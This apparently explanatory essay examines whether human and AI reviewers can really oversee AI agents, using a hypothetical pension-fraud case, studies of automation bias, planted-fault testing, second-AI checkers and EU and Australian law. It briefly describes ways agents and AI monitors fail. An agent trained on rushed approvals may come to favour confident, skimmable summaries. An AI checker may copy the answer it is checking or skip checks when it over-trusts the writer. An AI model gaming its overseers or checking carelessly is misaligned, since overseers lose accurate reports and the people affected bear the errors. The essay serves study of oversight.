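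*Trusting the Tool* gives a likely reason in its summary of earlier research, which found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. The pension office could show the original letter beside the file and mark every difference. That would help a reviewer notice the typed email, but she would still have to call to find out who sent it.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

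Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing an agent the longer they do it. An agent produces more material than a person can follow and keeps asking for permission, so people start to approve without reading. Because the agent does the work, they also lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. Companies may then train the agent on these careless approvals, which rewards it for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

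The experiments on automation bias support the first part of the argument well. The evidence that people lose their skill is more mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at catching defects than people who rarely did. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners caught 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

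The claim about training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential feedback loop and do not measure it in a working system. Long-term evidence is generally scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The programming experiment gives the objection some support. Participants caught 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and participants remained just as confident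 when they were wrong. If feedback helped, the office's reviewers would need it too, but they rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the agent's answer is a popular proposal. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced overreliance. However, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no clear advantage in accuracy. In the trial, 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who judged first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about how well doctors catch bad advice.

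Judging first can also make people stubborn. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which people answered, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Everyone judged first, so the study can't show how much that order helped. The pension office could have its reviewers judge first on the 90 requests a day they have time to examine.

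Limiting the volume matters mostly because it gives reviewers more time for each request. If the agent sends them 5% of its requests, they get 25 a day and have 36 minutes for each, which is enough to read the letter, make the call and wait for a colleague's opinion. The agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review an office needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's results and 29.6% of the other's. At the pension office, those shares would be 196 and 148 requests a day.

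Giving reviewers fewer requests helps only if they get the right ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which results reach the reviewers as well as on how competent they are. The tests of agents' own escalation suggest that an agent that is confidently wrong will not flag its mistake. The reviewers should therefore also see some requests the agent considered routine, without being told which these are. If they examined 20 of these a day, a 1% error rate would produce about four errors a month, but a fraud would appear in the sample only about once every four years.

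Planting faults is a better way to test whether reviewers catch rare frauds. Suppose the office plants 100 a month, or about five a day, and the reviewers catch 80. Their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to show a serious decline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what people find when they have enough time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that a reviewer who never overrides an agent known to make errors is "not reviewing, whatever the process document says."

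Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert, but this is less certain. The programming experiment suggests that a visible failure might do so for only one task, and no office could plant a fault in every second request to maintain the effect. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a missed fault as a signal that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could turn into a performance score.

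The people affected often know things that no reviewer does. A pensioner knows whether he asked to change his account, so the office could write to his old address and call his old number, then wait a few days before paying into the new account. This check uses information from outside the file and doesn't depend on anyone's alertness. It would have to work for people who are ill, abroad or moving house, and a pensioner whose old account has closed can't wait long for his money.

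A formal appeal helps most when the office has wrongly refused something, because the person then has a reason to complain. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's software for deciding who is eligible for welfare, where a caseworker makes the final decision. They worked with eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to list what could still go wrong, including wrongful decisions that people cannot contest. People can use an appeal only if the office gives the facts behind its decision and someone with time to investigate reads the appeal. Pausing any debt until that review also matters, as it did for Australians with false Robodebt debts.

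Of these remedies, limiting the volume and contacting the pensioner seem the most useful for the pension office because they give somebody the time or information to discover the fraud. Planting faults can then show whether the arrangement works.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI could check all 500 requests a day without its attention fading. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a model from one company reviewed the work of a model from another and raised at least one substantial problem in eight of 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

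How much a checker adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 100 faulty requests arrive and the agent wrongly approves 20. A checker that catches 80% of all faults would miss only four of those 20 if its errors were independent of the agent's. But the 20 are probably the hardest cases, and two models trained on similar data may fail on the same cases. If the checker catches only six of them, 14 get through. The checker could catch 80 of the 100 faults in either case, so the office has to test it on the faults the agent missed. In Wang's study of home-care staffing, the old and new models shared most of their mistakes.

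A checker can also copy the answer it is supposed to check. Everett and colleagues compared an AI's diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them beforehand, and in 3% when it had not. An office should therefore have the checker reach its own decision before it sees the agent's.

A reviewer's beliefs about the agent's reliability also matter. Lijo had one AI review short financial briefs written by another. When told that the writer made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment was small and used only one model, but the result resembles over-trust in people.

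Even two models with completely different weaknesses would miss the pension fraud if both read only the file, which doesn't show who sent the request. A checker that calls the pensioner would be far more useful than a cleverer one that reads the same documents.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The act also names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organizations that use them. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the pension office decides whether a reviewer handles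 25 or 250 requests a day.

These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation, which Cooley reports took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). An AI system that decides who qualifies for a public benefit counts as high-risk. One that only changes the account an existing pension is paid into may not, although a mistake could cost the pensioner just as much.

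Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes, but still requires safeguards in those cases. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

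Adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. European regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to do more than make a token gesture. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An office whose reviewers approve a request every 1.8 minutes could have trouble showing that a person really made the decisions.

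Australia has moved more slowly since Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions that would require plain explanations, provide a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules a system applies. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. From December 10, 2026, privacy law will also require organizations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make, or substantially contribute to, decisions that could significantly affect people. This may help people realize that software was involved, but it does not give them a human reviewer.

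### Protection or legitimacy?

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that people need someone who can hear their explanation and has the power to change the result. A legal duty also stops an office from removing that person to save money. Michigan's experience gives them some support. Reviewers later reversed nearly half of the fraud findings in which staff had been involved, but that was a smaller share than for findings made without staff.

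Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human review can do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot perform the oversight these rules require, so the rules make flawed systems appear safe. He argues that they also shift blame from the agencies that chose the system to the employee who approved its output. In an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen, summarized in *Man and machine*, people who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions about defendants than people who did not, but less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone. The score's effect on their decisions also differed by the defendant's race.

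The evidence supports Green's criticism of human review when the reviewer has 1.8 minutes and a one-line summary. It gives less support to a case against review in general, since reviewers with time to read the cited evidence they were given did better with AI than without. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), which examines Article 14, includes self-control and access to the relevant facts among the conditions an overseer must meet. A law that requires a reviewer without ensuring these conditions can produce the outcome Green describes.

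Green would require an agency to show that its proposed form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm. The pension office could do this by repeating the test it ran before the change, when its clerks caught 41 of 50 planted faults. If the agent and two reviewers, working at full volume, catch only 25 of a similar set, the office has lost part of its old safeguard, even though a person approved every request.
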